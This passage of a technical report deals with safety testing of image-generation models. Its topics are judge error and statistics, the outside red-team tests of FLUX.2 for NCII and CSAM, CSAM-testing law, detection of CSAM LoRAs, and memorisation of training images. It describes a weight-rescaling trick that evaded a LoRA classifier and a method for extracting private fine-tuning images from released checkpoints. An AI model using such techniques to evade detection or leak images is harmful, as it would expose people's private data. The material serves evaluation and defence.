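Some simple algebra shows why the absolute rates differ. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe pictures, $s$ the share of unsafe pictures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe pictures that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

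$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$

Suppose 20% of the pictures are unsafe. A judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the safe pictures will flag 18.4% of all the pictures. A judge that catches 45% and wrongly flags 1% will flag 9.8%. If the share of unsafe pictures caught ($s$) and the share of safe pictures wrongly flagged ($f$) stay the same between two checkpoints, the measured change is $(s-f)$ times the true change. A true rise of 10 percentage points would then appear as 7.7 points with the first judge and 4.4 with the second, so both would correctly show an increase.

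But post-training can change $s$ and $f$. If training makes the pictures clearer and the first judge now catches 90% of the unsafe ones, the rate it measures will rise by 2 points even though the true rate hasn't changed. Using several judges gives some protection, because they are unlikely to be affected equally, but they could all detect unsafe content more easily in clearer pictures.

Judges are also less accurate on new kinds of pictures. Li and colleagues compared judges by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct (1 is perfect). One classifier, Multiheaded, scored 0.94 on its own test set but 0.50 and 0.18 on two others. A judge's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new model's output.

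People also disagree with judges, and with one another, about what is harmful. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected pictures that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 classified 55.5% of them as safe. Its default settings cover only sexual, violent and dangerous content, which probably explains some of the disagreement, but sexually explicit pictures were the hardest for it to detect. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and a group of raters trained on a policy all agreed that a picture was unsafe in only 9% of cases. All three often missed biased pictures that a more diverse group of people had objected to. Some of these differences are errors by the judges, but others are disagreements about the policy, which a better classifier would not resolve.

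### Checking a sample by hand

Checking a sample of images by hand gives an estimate of the judge's errors on the model under test. The sample has to include both images the judge passed and images it flagged. Each checkpoint needs a new sample because the judge's errors may have changed.

Suppose a judge flags 2,530 of 10,000 pictures, and people look at 200 of the flagged pictures and 200 of the others, chosen at random. They find that 170 of the flagged pictures (85%) and 4 of the others (2%) are really unsafe. The corrected estimate is

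$2530 \times 0.85 + 7470 \times 0.02 \approx 2300$

or 23%, with a margin of about 2 points either way. Just over half of that uncertainty comes from the pictures the judge passed, because each one in the sample stands for about 37 others.

Li and colleagues describe a sensible procedure in which two people label each picture independently and a third joins in if they disagree. In a comparison of checkpoints, the labellers shouldn't know which one made each picture. They should also note whether the picture matches the request and looks plausible, as in the stricter measure of Han and colleagues.

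### How large a difference has to be

Random variation puts a limit on what a test can show. Take the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, in which the unsafe rate of the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, with 10,000 pictures at each point. Treating all the pictures as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$\sqrt{\dfrac{0.166 \times 0.834}{10000} + \dfrac{0.253 \times 0.747}{10000}} \approx 0.0057$

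or just under 0.6 points. The 95% interval around the rise of 8.7 points therefore runs from about 7.6 to 9.8, so a rise this large is not an accident of sampling. The interval doesn't cover errors by the judge, or the variation that would come from training the model again.

The two sets of pictures came from the same prompts, and a paired analysis can use this. It looks only at prompts whose result changed. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that went from safe to unsafe and $c$ the share that went from unsafe to safe. The rise is $b - c$, and its standard error with $n$ prompts is

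$\sqrt{\dfrac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$

If 12.7% of the prompts got worse and 4.0% got better, the rise would still be 8.7 points, but the standard error would fall to 0.4. Pairing usually reduces the standard error because a prompt that produces an unsafe picture at one checkpoint is more likely to do so at the next. With several pictures per prompt, the tester should calculate a rate for each prompt before comparing checkpoints, because 16 pictures from one prompt are not independent tests.

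Results by category are much less precise. With 1,000 prompts in a category, a rise from 5% to 7% has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the tester ignores pairing, so it could be chance. Among 14 categories, one may well cross the usual threshold for significance by chance. The tester still has to report the category results, because an average can hide large differences between them. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, PixArt-α had an average risk of 77%, but 21% for explicit pornography and 95% for terrifying scenes.

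For the most serious categories, the developer hopes to see no failures, but even that result doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in 3,800 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3800}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.08%, so that is the 95% upper bound. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce roughly 800 unsafe images. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, not to new kinds of attack.

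### The outside tests of FLUX.2

The outside tests that Black Forest Labs commissioned for FLUX.2 are among the few that follow an open model through post-training. The firm Cinder tested all five models before their release, using about 3,800 prompts that focused on NCII and CSAM. Some prompts were text only, and others included one or more images for the model to alter. They ranged from direct requests to disguised ones and requests that combined harmless-looking elements. People labelled the results and noted how a model had avoided producing an unsafe image, for instance by ignoring the request or cropping the image.

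The company reports less than a tenth as many failures in its released models as in other popular open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also reports that targeted post-training reduced failures by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints. In the PRX experiment, tuning on attractive pictures increased failures.

It is harder to tell how safe the models are, because the company gives failure rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, Hunyuan Image 3.0. A 98% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 1%, or from 5% to 0.1%. The company also doesn't explain in its announcement what training the earlier checkpoints had already received. The tests differed between models, because those that accept only text were tested only with the text attacks. Cinder didn't test what happens after someone fine-tunes the released weights or adds a LoRA, which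 is a serious gap for an open model. The company expects its safeguards to make this harder, but gives no measurements.

Black Forest Labs also paid for the tests, chose what to publish and competes with the companies whose models did worse. This doesn't make the results wrong, and using an outside tester and human labels is better practice than most developers report. However, the full results by model and category would be more convincing than the summary.

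### The law on testing for CSAM

The announcement doesn't explain the legal arrangements for the CSAM part of the test, so other developers can't simply copy it. US law makes it illegal to generate such material for any purpose, as MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* notes, and many other countries have similar laws. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation without Generation* that even an unsuccessful attempt is unlawful in the United States and some other places, so a tester can't rely on the model to refuse. Sexual prompts about adults carry some risk too, because the model may draw someone who looks like a child. The team should agree with a lawyer on how to handle this risk before generating anything.

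Under Britain's old law, developers could be criminally liable for making such images even to test a model's safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). In November 2025 the government proposed an exception, a "technology testing defence" covering child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography, which Lord Hanson introduced to the House of Lords (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Ministers would choose who could use it, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers.

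The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the testing defence is in force yet. A developer in Britain should assume that the old liability still applies until it has confirmed that the defence is in force and that it is an authorised tester. The Act also creates an offence covering AI models optimised to produce CSAM, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks the section on such image generators in England and Wales as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

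### Testing without generating images

In July 2026 MIT announced Gaussian probing, a method that avoids the legal problem by never producing an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed it with Thorn, a child-safety charity, to find LoRAs trained on CSAM.

1. The program adds the LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
2. It runs 30 denoising steps and, at each one, records the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at a few chosen layers. It never decodes the result into an image.
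3. It averages the activations over the steps, and then over many different draws of noise.
4. A simple linear classifier, trained on LoRAs of known types, uses these averages to sort the new LoRA into one of three classes: ordinary, adult sexual content or CSAM.

For one layer, the averages form the vector

$\Phi(\Delta) = \dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$

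where $\Delta$ is the LoRA, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ draws of noise, $T$ is the number of steps and $H^{(t)}$ is the set of activations at step $t$. The idea is that a LoRA changes how the network processes any input, even pure noise, and that LoRAs trained on similar subjects change it in similar ways. The team could have searched for the noise that best separates the classes, but decided against it. Such a search might lead towards illegal images, and a court might see it as intent to create them.

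The researchers first tested the idea on legal material, training 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They compared probing with a simpler classifier that works directly on the LoRA's weights. Both methods worked well, but the simpler classifier could often distinguish LoRAs trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise particular datasets instead of sexual content.

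The simpler classifier was also easier to evade. The team took LoRAs from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and rescaled their weights to imitate someone trying to escape detection. The simpler classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sexual LoRA higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The AUROC for probing rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

For the main test, authorised organisations kept the CSAM LoRAs, and the researchers never possessed them. Probing identified all 18 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Because these samples are small, the earlier calculation for tests without failures gives true miss rates that could be as high as 15%, 8% and 4%, with 95% confidence, even for LoRAs similar to those tested. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection in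 practice.

For two of the base models, the method wrongly classed under 1% of ordinary LoRAs as CSAM. The rate was 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev, possibly because security and computing limits allowed only 4 draws of noise instead of 512. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 harmless uploads, so a flag can justify a closer look but not an accusation. Some of the flagged adult LoRAs may have been correct detections, since their exact training data is unknown.

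A second method, from *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), examines a LoRA's weights without running the model. It takes the matrix of changes that the LoRA makes to each layer, extracts the main direction of the change (the leading singular vector), and joins these directions into one long vector. This needs no GPU, and the paper reports that the vector can be used to identify the subject a LoRA was trained on. Scaling a layer's weights wouldn't change the direction, so the trick that fooled the simpler classifier shouldn't work here, although other tricks might.

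Both methods examine LoRAs, so a developer can't use them to find out whether its own new checkpoint can produce CSAM. Gaussian probing detects whether someone trained a LoRA directly on such material. But a full model might produce such images without that training, by combining what it has learned about children and about adult sexual content. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave the testing of pretrained models to future work. Until such a test exists, a developer without legal authorisation has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what its training data contained and how the model handles adult nudity.

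## How post-training affects the copying of training images

A model can also produce near-copies of individual training images. Post-training can change how often this happens, and whether it becomes more or less common seems to depend on the stage. Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of images can make a model copy those images if it runs for too long, while one form of distillation has reduced copying in experiments. There seem to be no measurements of how preference optimisation or reinforcement learning affects copying.

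### Exact, template and partial copies

An exact copy reproduces nearly all of a training image. A template copy stays close to the original but changes some details, such as the pattern on a phone case in a product photograph. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) find in *You Don't Need All That Attention* that the two kinds leave different traces inside the network, so a method that suppresses one can fail on the other.

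Partial copies reproduce only one region, such as the background or a single object. Some papers, including *Finding DoRI* (2025), count these as template copies too. Much of the work on Stable Diffusion treats an SSCD score of 0.7 as the boundary between exact and template copies, according to *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025). A single score for the whole image can easily miss a copied background, so the paper proposes a separate measure.

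A partial copy can be as small as a watermark. *MMDT* (2025), a broad comparison of image and multimodal models, found that six open text-to-image models tended to reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark. Partial copying may also be an early sign of full copying. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), which used synthetic data, describes models that reproduce fragments of their training examples before whole ones.

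### Privacy and copyright

A model that copies a medical scan or a private portrait may reveal it to anyone who types a similar caption. For copyright, the main questions are whether a generated near-copy infringes and whether the weights count as a copy. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), models rarely reproduce images pixel for pixel, but diffusion models like Stable Diffusion clearly memorise some of their training data.

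In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claims about training and about particular outputs before the judgment, so the court didn't decide whether a generated near-copy infringes. Getty won a narrow trademark claim over watermarks in pictures from early versions of the model. This was a first-instance ruling on UK law, and a court might rule differently on a model that is shown to reproduce a claimant's pictures.

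### Why models copy

The denoising objective pushes a model towards copying. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that a network that minimised this objective perfectly on a finite set of images would generate only those images. Real models produce new pictures because training stops well short of a perfect fit. The more closely a model fits a particular image, the more likely it is to copy that image.

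Duplicates in the training data lead to copying by giving one picture more weight. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a model trained on data with 64 duplicated images, at least one of them present 400 times. About a third of the model's samples (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of those images. When the researchers applied the model repeatedly, images that had appeared eight or more times in the data were stable points to which it returned, while images that had appeared once faded away.

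Distinctive captions help a model reproduce its training images. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* tested an extreme case, in which every photograph had its own label, using the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset. Over 65% of the resulting model's outputs were copies, while a model trained without labels produced none. Random labels led to about as much copying as correct ones, so the labels didn't have to describe the pictures.

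How a model encodes captions can also make copying worse. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused space after a short prompt by repeating an end-of-text marker, whose encoding summarises the whole prompt. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that this padding causes much of the model's exact copying, because it repeats the summary more than 30 times.

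Strong guidance amplifies a memory that already exists. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, analyse an idealised denoiser. At the first step it sees only noise, so its estimate without the prompt is roughly the average of all training images, $\mu$. If the model has memorised the image $x^*$ that belongs to the prompt, its estimate with the prompt is already close to $x^*$. Guidance of strength $g$ combines the two into approximately

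$\mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$

With $g = 5$, the result lies five times as far from the average as the memorised picture, in the same direction. The program then feeds a partly denoised version of this result back into the network. That input contains traces of the memorised picture, so the network can start to predict the picture even when it runs without the prompt.

### Extraction and deduplication since 2023

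*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that people could recover training images from diffusion models by generating many images and searching them for copies. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had memorised 1,280 images. Copies were much rarer in Stable Diffusion, where a search through 175 million generated images found fewer than one memorised image per million.

Some pictures also seem easier to memorise than others. The same study trained a GAN (an older type of image generator) on half of CIFAR-10. Of the 361 images the GAN memorised, 244 were also among the 1,280 that the diffusion model memorised. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 10.

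Many developers, including Krea and MOSI.AI, now remove duplicates from their training data to reduce copying. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 grouped images by their SSCD features and removed near-duplicates to prevent exact copies. It is less clear how much this helps. In the 2023 study, removing near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retraining the model reduced copying, but the researchers did not consider the drop substantial.

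Evidence from later models is mixed. Kim and No report that exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they attribute to its different padding. But its training data also changed, which may be part of the reason. *MMDT*, by contrast, found more memorisation in later Stable Diffusion models, with the most in version 2. The results may differ because the two studies measured memorisation differently. *MMDT* found it mainly at the level of concepts, where a model can score highly by drawing the same subject as a training picture without copying the picture.

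There is little evidence about memorisation in newer models. Kim and No note that nobody has yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for it. Researchers who want a newer model that copies training images often have to train one to do so. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026), for example, fine-tuned SDXL on 51 images known to cause copying in older models.

Cleaning the pretraining data does not prevent a model from copying images in a small fine-tuning set, because fine-tuning repeats each image many times, whether or not the set contains duplicates.

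### Supervised fine-tuning

Models begin to copy training images after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of images in the training set. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found this by training models with about half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. At first, each model's error fell on both its training images and held-out images. Then the two errors diverged, and copies began to appear. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% with the largest set to 100% with smaller ones.

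If $P$ is the number of images and $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ the step at which copying begins, the finding is

$\tau_{\text{mem}} \propto P$

A model first learns patterns that many images share, and the time this takes depends little on the number of training images, $P$. To copy one picture, it also has to learn the details specific to that picture, which make up only $1/P$ of the training signal, so the model takes longer to learn them when $P$ is large. By the same logic, a picture with ten duplicates in the set should be copied sooner than the rest. Duplication and small training sets would then both lead to copying by increasing a picture's share of the training signal.

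Favero and colleagues showed the two phases in an experiment on faces. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and started both from the same noise. At first the models produced nearly identical faces, though they shared no training pictures. Later their outputs diverged, and each model's faces came to resemble its own training set.

In the test closest to ordinary post-training, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned images in batches of 16. At each of two checkpoints, they generated 200 images and used SSCD to measure how similar each image was to its nearest training picture. After 8,192 steps, or about 16 uses of each picture, the generated images were about as different from the training pictures as those pictures were from one another. After 262,144 steps, or about 512 uses of each picture, the similarity had doubled and some outputs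 were recognisable copies. Runs on smaller subsets showed the same proportional relationship, though the team judged when copying began in those runs from the error curves rather than by counting copies.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 8,000 images, finds that copying begins after about 8,000 steps, and so stops training at 6,000. The developer then keeps only the best 2,000 images and changes nothing else. With a quarter of the images, copying should begin after about a quarter of the steps, or 2,000. Training for 6,000 steps would now be three times as long as it takes for copying to begin, even though the developer has only improved the data.

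This extrapolation worked fairly well on CIFAR-10, where a fit to sets of up to 2,048 images predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12%. But the constant of proportionality depends on the training settings. Favero and colleagues argue that the onset depends on the number of training steps, not on how many times the model sees each image, because the batch size made almost no difference to the onset in small test networks. The learning rate (the size of each update) probably also matters. A developer who changes these settings should measure the onset again.

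The original fine-tuning runs on Alchemist, described earlier, took 20,000 steps on about 3,100 pictures, or more than six steps per picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was close to the onset of copying at one step per picture and copied some of its training images at 32. If the same threshold applied to the Alchemist runs, the original schedule would have gone well past it, and the shortened schedule of 1,000 steps would have stopped long before it. This is only a rough guide because the models and learning rates were different, but it suggests testing for copies whenever a model is fine-tuned for many steps on a small, attractive dataset.

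### LoRA files

A LoRA has less room to store pictures than a full set of weights. Its capacity is set by its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten object classes, using either the caption "a picture" for every photograph or captions that named the class. The table gives the share of generated images that were copies.

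| Fine-tuning method | 500 images, same caption | 500 images, class captions | 1,000 images, class captions | 2,000 images, class captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 0.20% | 2.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All weights | 20.63% | 38.79% | 10.67% | 0.21% |

Copying increased with rank and with more specific captions, and fell as the training set grew. Even at rank 1,024, the LoRA copied far less than full fine-tuning did. But people often train LoRAs on a few dozen pictures or fewer, so the lack of copying at rank 16 is weak evidence that those LoRAs won't copy.

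Duplicate training images can make a LoRA copy heavily. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 50 images 50 times in the training data. With portraits and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generated images had an average SSCD score of 0.93 against the repeated images. Removing the duplicates before training lowered the average to 0.53. The researchers used such heavy duplication because copying in LoRAs is otherwise relatively weak, so their scores are not typical of ordinary LoRAs. But they point out that an uploader could duplicate images deliberately, and people who download the LoRA would not see the training data.

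### Private images in released checkpoints

Attackers can recover some fine-tuning images from a released checkpoint. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) recovered about 20% of these images in most cases by comparing fine-tuned models with the public models they came from. The method also worked on checkpoints that other people had posted online. By default, it assumes that the attacker has the training captions, which some uploaders publish.

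These models were tuned on very small sets, such as ten paintings by one artist, so the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to a developer's SFT set of thousands of images. The figure is most worrying for someone who tunes a model on patients' scans or family photographs and shares the model. The method could also help an artist show that somebody had used their work without permission.

Publishing the checkpoints from before and after post-training helps outsiders study the process, but it also gives an attacker both models needed for this kind of comparison. The benefit probably outweighs the risk when the tuning set is large and contains nothing private, but a developer with a small private set should test for leakage before publishing both checkpoints.

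### Distillation

A student model doesn't necessarily inherit everything its teacher has memorised. Jiang and Zou (April 2026) reported in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* that consistency distillation can reduce copying considerably. This method trains the student to predict the same finished picture from two neighbouring points on the teacher's path from noise to picture.

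The experiments deliberately used teachers that copied. The CIFAR-10 teachers were trained on 3,000 to 6,000 images, and the teachers for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, on 5,000 to 10,000. An output counted as a copy if its SSCD score against a training image was above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, copies fell from 18–22% of the teachers' outputs to 0.4–2.8% of the students'. On ImageNet, they fell from 17–30% to about 2–3%. Image quality stayed similar, so the drop in copying wasn't simply a result of worse images.

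A further test repeated only some of the images, as happens in real datasets. On CIFAR-10, the share of copies in the repeated classes fell from 75% to 34%, which is still high. On ImageNet, it fell from 7% to zero.

The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are more modest. The teacher was a version that Jiang and Zou had fine-tuned on 200 captioned images, each repeated ten times, together with 600 to 1,000 ordinary images. The student generated pictures in four steps.

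| Ordinary images added | Mean similarity, teacher → student | Highest similarity, teacher → student | Agreement with prompt (CLIP score), teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.361 → 0.338 | 0.605 → 0.577 | 0.227 → 0.221 |
| 800 | 0.339 → 0.300 | 0.554 → 0.519 | 0.224 → 0.215 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 → 0.269 | 0.627 → 0.549 | 0.213 → 0.204 |

Mean similarity fell by 6–11%, but agreement with the prompt also fell, by 3–4%. Some of the drop in similarity may therefore have occurred because the students followed the training captions less closely. None of the teachers' outputs reached 0.7, the usual threshold for an exact copy, so this test provides little evidence about whether distillation stops a text-to-image model from producing exact copies.

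Jiang and Zou explain the effect with a simplified network, in which consistency distillation mostly reinforces patterns common to many images and has little effect on those specific to one. It is unclear whether this applies to other kinds of distillation. With Krea's distribution-matching method, for example, a student that matched its teacher perfectly would also reproduce the teacher's copies of training images. Copying can also rise gradually during consistency distillation, though in these experiments it stayed well below the teacher's level.

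### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

No published study seems to have measured copying in a text-to-image model before and after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward. The concern that these stages increase copying is therefore an inference.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on pictures it has generated, so it can't learn to copy a photograph it was never trained on. But it could learn to reproduce an already memorised photograph more often. Suppose a model given the prompt "a mountain lake at dawn" occasionally produces a near-copy of a professional photograph from its pretraining data. If the reward model scores that picture above the average for pictures generated from the same prompt, training will make the near-copy more likely.

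Preference optimisation shows the model fixed images, so the model could in principle memorise the preferred ones, especially if a developer reuses a small set of pairs many times. But Krea found that the likelihood of both images in a pair can fall during DPO, which would make the model less likely to memorise either. Many preference datasets consist of generated images, and copying those usually matters less for privacy.

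Reinforcement learning can also be used to reduce copying. *Steering Away from Memorization* uses it to train a separate controller that steers generation away from memorised images without changing the image model's weights. The reward was designed for this purpose, so the result doesn't show how rewards for beauty or prompt-following affect copying.

Testers can confuse copying with diversity collapse, because both can make a model produce much the same picture from every seed. A memorised prompt often produces the same training image each time, whereas a model that has settled on one high-reward image may be repeating a picture that isn't in its training data. For example, a model that returns one invented face fifty times for "a portrait of a queen" has lost variety without exposing anyone's photograph. Copying can also occur in varied outputs, such as fifty different scenes that all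 contain the face and pose from one real portrait. Testers therefore have to compare the outputs with the training images as well as with one another.

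## Testing for copied images and preventing them

It is hard to decide how closely a generated picture must resemble a training image to count as a copy. A picture generated from an image's caption will usually resemble the image a little, even if the model was never trained on that image.

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) compare each suspect image with control images that the model hasn't memorised. They tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it should work on any checkpoint whose training images are available.

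### The audit step by step

1. Choose the candidates. From the pretraining data, take images that appear many times or have rare captions, because the model is most likely to have memorised those. A small fine-tuning set can go in whole.
2. Generate several pictures from each candidate's caption.
3. Compare each picture with the original using SSCD. The SSCD network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Take the median score for each candidate.
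4. Do exactly the same for the control images, using their own captions, and see where each candidate ranks among them.
5. Correct for having tested many candidates.

The ranking in step 4 gives a p-value. With $N$ controls, it is

$p = \dfrac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$

If 2 of 300 controls score at least as high as the candidate, $p$ is 3/301, or about 0.01. An image that the model hasn't memorised would score this high only about 1% of the time.

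Step 5 uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the $m$ candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and certifies the first $k$ images as memorised. On average, at most 5% of the certified images will be false discoveries, though the chance of error for a particular image may be higher.

Majhi and Bagchi took their candidates from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images. Only 61 of the original images were still online. With 300 controls and 12 pictures per control, the audit certified 36 of the 61. The median score was 0.46 for the certified images and about 0.06 for the controls. As a check, they ran 20,000 trials in which they set aside 61 controls and treated them as candidates. The audit certified at least one of these controls in only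 0.01% of the trials.

As a group, the other 25 images scored slightly higher than the controls, so the model may reproduce some of them weakly or occasionally.

### Choosing the controls

A fair test for copying measures how closely the pictures generated from a caption resemble that caption's own image, and compares the result with the same measurement on control images. The caption then has the same effect on both sides of the comparison. The most natural calibration instead checks whether the pictures resemble the caption's own image more than they resemble random images. Even without any copying, they will do so far more often than chance would predict, because the caption describes its image. When Majhi and Bagchi tried the comparison with random images on 2,365 controls, it produced 596 false discoveries.

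To save effort, they also tried generating one picture for each of many controls and drawing random groups from the pool. This made the controls' median scores look about a third as variable as they are, because each group mixed different captions. With this shortcut, the audit certified 47 images instead of 36.

A developer can get good controls for a fine-tuning set by randomly holding out some of the selected images before training. These images also allow a simpler test of whether the model copies at all. The tester counts the generated pictures that are near-duplicates of training images and subtracts the number that are near-duplicates of held-out images. A program then shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" many times and records how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

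In tests on small models, this count flagged all four that copied heavily and none of the 24 that copied little or nothing. A cruder measure, the share of pictures whose nearest real image was a training image, flagged 7 of those 24. A model's pictures can be slightly closer to its training images than to other real images without copying any of them. Ten copies planted among 500 pictures were enough to trigger the count every time. The count doesn't show which images were copied, so a developer who gets a positive result still needs the image-by-image audit.

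The tester also has to decide what counts as the original, because Stable Diffusion 2 often reproduces a layout shared by many images, such as one room photographed with dozens of different floors. Majhi and Bagchi tested 164 images linked to prompts that the model was known to have memorised, most of them pictures of flooring. The ordinary audit certified none of them as copied. Of 1,576 generated pictures, 1,184 had a similarity score above 0.5 with at least one image in the collection, but only 40 did with the image matched to their own caption. Comparing each picture with the whole collection revealed the copying. The error rate of this method is less certain because the controls were general web images, not flooring.

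### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Most studies skip the controls and count an image as copied if its score passes a fixed threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are all in use, and none comes with an error rate.

MemBench's rule flags an image if any picture generated from its prompts scores above 0.5. The rule flagged 39 of the 61 images and the audit flagged 36, but nine images were only on the rule's list and six only on the audit's.

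Most of the nine were real copies that typically appeared in only about 7% of the pictures, too few for a median to detect. The six were images that the model reproduced fairly consistently but never closely enough to pass 0.5.

The result of a rule based on the highest score also depends on how many pictures the tester generates. The benchmark has from 1 to 138 prompts per image. If each generated picture had a 1% chance of passing the threshold, the chance of an image being flagged would rise from 1% with one picture to 75% with 138.

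The remedy is to calibrate the highest score in the same way as the median. With 12 pictures for every candidate and every control, the calibrated maximum certified about 46 of the 61 images. A developer should probably report both the median and the maximum to show what a prompt can produce as well as what it usually produces, because one copy in 12 pictures may be enough to cause privacy or copyright problems.

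### How many controls an audit needs

The lowest p-value that an audit can give is $1/(N+1)$, when no control scores as high as the candidate. Suppose that a model has memorised only one of 61 candidates. That image has to pass the test at $k = 1$, where the limit is

$\dfrac{0.05}{61} \approx 0.00082$

So $N + 1$ must be at least $61/0.05 = 1{,}220$, which requires at least 1,219 controls. With 300 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0033, so the audit can certify either no images or at least five. For Majhi and Bagchi, 300 controls were enough because the model had memorised so many of their candidates.

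In general, certifying $k$ images out of $m$ candidates takes at least $20m/k - 1$ controls. A photographer testing a single picture needs 19. A developer testing a whole fine-tuning set of 8,000 images needs 1,599 if the model copies a hundred of them, but 159,999 if it copies only one. It is therefore worth narrowing the list beforehand, for instance to duplicated images, as long as the tester doesn't use the similarity scores themselves to do so. (If a picture is obviously the same photograph, nobody needs a p-value to see it. The statistics matter for borderline cases and for counting.)

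Extra effort should go into adding more controls rather than making more pictures of each. On this benchmark, testing with two pictures per image certified as many images as testing with twelve, but two pictures are too few to find occasional copies.

### Comparing two checkpoints

A model can still produce copies of its pretraining images after fine-tuning. The audit certified 35 of the 61 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 for Realistic Vision 5.1, a popular community fine-tune of it. Of those 30, 29 were among the 36 certified for version 1.4. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model therefore has to test for copies of the pretraining images too.

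The fall from 35 to 30 doesn't prove that fine-tuning reduced copying, since an image near the cut-off can drop off the list by chance. A better test is to compare each image's score at the two checkpoints and subtract any change in the scores of control pictures, which must be generated separately for each checkpoint with the same settings.

### Auditing without the training images

An outside auditor can run the full audit only on images they already have. Photographers can test their own published pictures, with unpublished ones from the same shoots as controls. Researchers can test images from public collections such as LAION, but no outsider can do the same for a private fine-tuning set.

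Open weights do allow an auditor to look for prompts that seem memorised. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, found that such prompts make the model take unusually large steps during denoising, because guidance amplifies the memory. Their method first records the normal step sizes for 50 ordinary prompts. For a new prompt, it then calculates

$s_t = \left|\dfrac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right|$

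where $\delta_t$ is the change in the latent at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal step size. The largest $s_t$ is the prompt's score.

The test used 500 memorised and 500 ordinary prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method caught about 90% of the memorised prompts using one seed and 99% using eight. Half of the test prompts were memorised, a much higher share than is typical. If 100 prompts in a million were memorised, the method would catch 99 of them using eight seeds, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

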